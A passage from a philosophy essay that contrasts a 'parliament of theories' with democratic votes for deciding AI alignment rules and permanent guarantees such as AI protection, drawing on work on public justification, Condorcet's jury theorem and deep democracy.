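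A charter could follow the same division by agreeing early on shares of wealth or power and leaving moral questions open. MacAskill's case for temporary commitments would then conflict much less with the case for early deals than it first appears to.

### A parliament of theories and a parliament of people

A parliament whose seats represent one person's credences can advise that person, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose a guarantee on others. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes this "justificatory gap" for the rules that AI systems should follow. If people knew which principles were correct, they could justify enforcing them on that basis. Since they don't, supporters of democracy hope to justify the rules politically, by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor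 a public vote would be enough alone.

The two kinds of parliament can produce different results even when everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose every member of a population has 60% credence in theories that favour a guarantee and 40% in theories that oppose it. If people vote for whatever they think is more likely to be right, the guarantee passes unanimously. In a parliament of theories, it gets 60 votes out of 100. The unanimous vote gives the government a strong mandate to enact the guarantee, but the chance that the guarantee is mistaken is still 40%, above the 23% limit for making it permanent.

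Condorcet's jury theorem supports treating agreement among many people as evidence that they are right, but only under certain conditions, including that they vote independently. If 1,001 people do so and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But voters' moral views are no more independent than philosophers' survey answers. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, and people are uncertain whether moral questions have one.

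The AI items would probably do very differently in a referendum than in a parliament of theories. All the voters in a referendum would be living humans, which would help the human veto. AI protection would benefit beings who couldn't vote, but the total utilitarian and suffering-focused delegates in a parliament of theories take those beings' interests into account. With effective altruists' credences, AI protection gets 67 votes in that parliament. A government that used this result to impose permanent protection on a hostile public would lack legitimacy, even if the protection was morally right.

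Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, consider the principle that governments should enforce only laws that can be justified to every reasonable person. They compare the risk of enforcing an unjustified law with the risk of failing to enforce a justified one. Reasonable people who object to a law may be right. Many moral theories also include a presumption against coercion, and no plausible theory includes one in favour of it. Objections are especially worrying if a law only has to be better than having no law, because anyone who still objects must think it does real harm.

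The principle is harder to defend when people disagree about who matters morally. Barrett and Schmidt imagine someone with only 5% credence that raising and killing animals in factory farms is wrong. They think this person should still find factory farming disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. A tax on meat could therefore be justified even if some reasonable people rejected it. They conclude that governments should give public justification a lot of weight but override it when the stakes are high enough. Objections to a policy count for more when more people share them or hold them more strongly.

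This exception could apply to sentient AIs, who might be even more numerous than farmed animals and whose moral status is also disputed. It supports enacting protection more strongly than making that protection permanent, because people who lose the vote have less to complain about if they can still change the law later. It doesn't support the limit on space settlement, since total utilitarians think the stakes are just as high on the other side.

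John proposes a "real life moral parliament", made up of people, that would give minorities more influence than a referendum does. In this "deep democracy", AGI would follow a process that responds to everyone's full set of values, including how much they care about each. A 51% majority couldn't simply get its way, and people with unusual values would keep some place in the future.

If the process uses bargaining, though, its results depend on the disagreement point, as they did in the charter vote. If the disagreement point is the status quo, people who are happy with it can demand large concessions for any change. If it is no future, people who think humanity should die out have the same advantage. An equal share of resources for everyone seems fairer, but many people would then keep their share and reject any compromise. A deep democracy can therefore claim that its results are legitimate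 only if it has a legitimate way to choose its disagreement point.

Neither parliament includes the future people who would live under a permanent guarantee for most of its existence. Barrett and Schmidt argue that a government owes more justification to insiders than to outsiders, partly because it coerces insiders. By that reasoning, future people are insiders, since the guarantee would bind them for far longer than it would bind anyone alive today. They can't object before the vote, so they will have a say only if they can repeal the guarantee.
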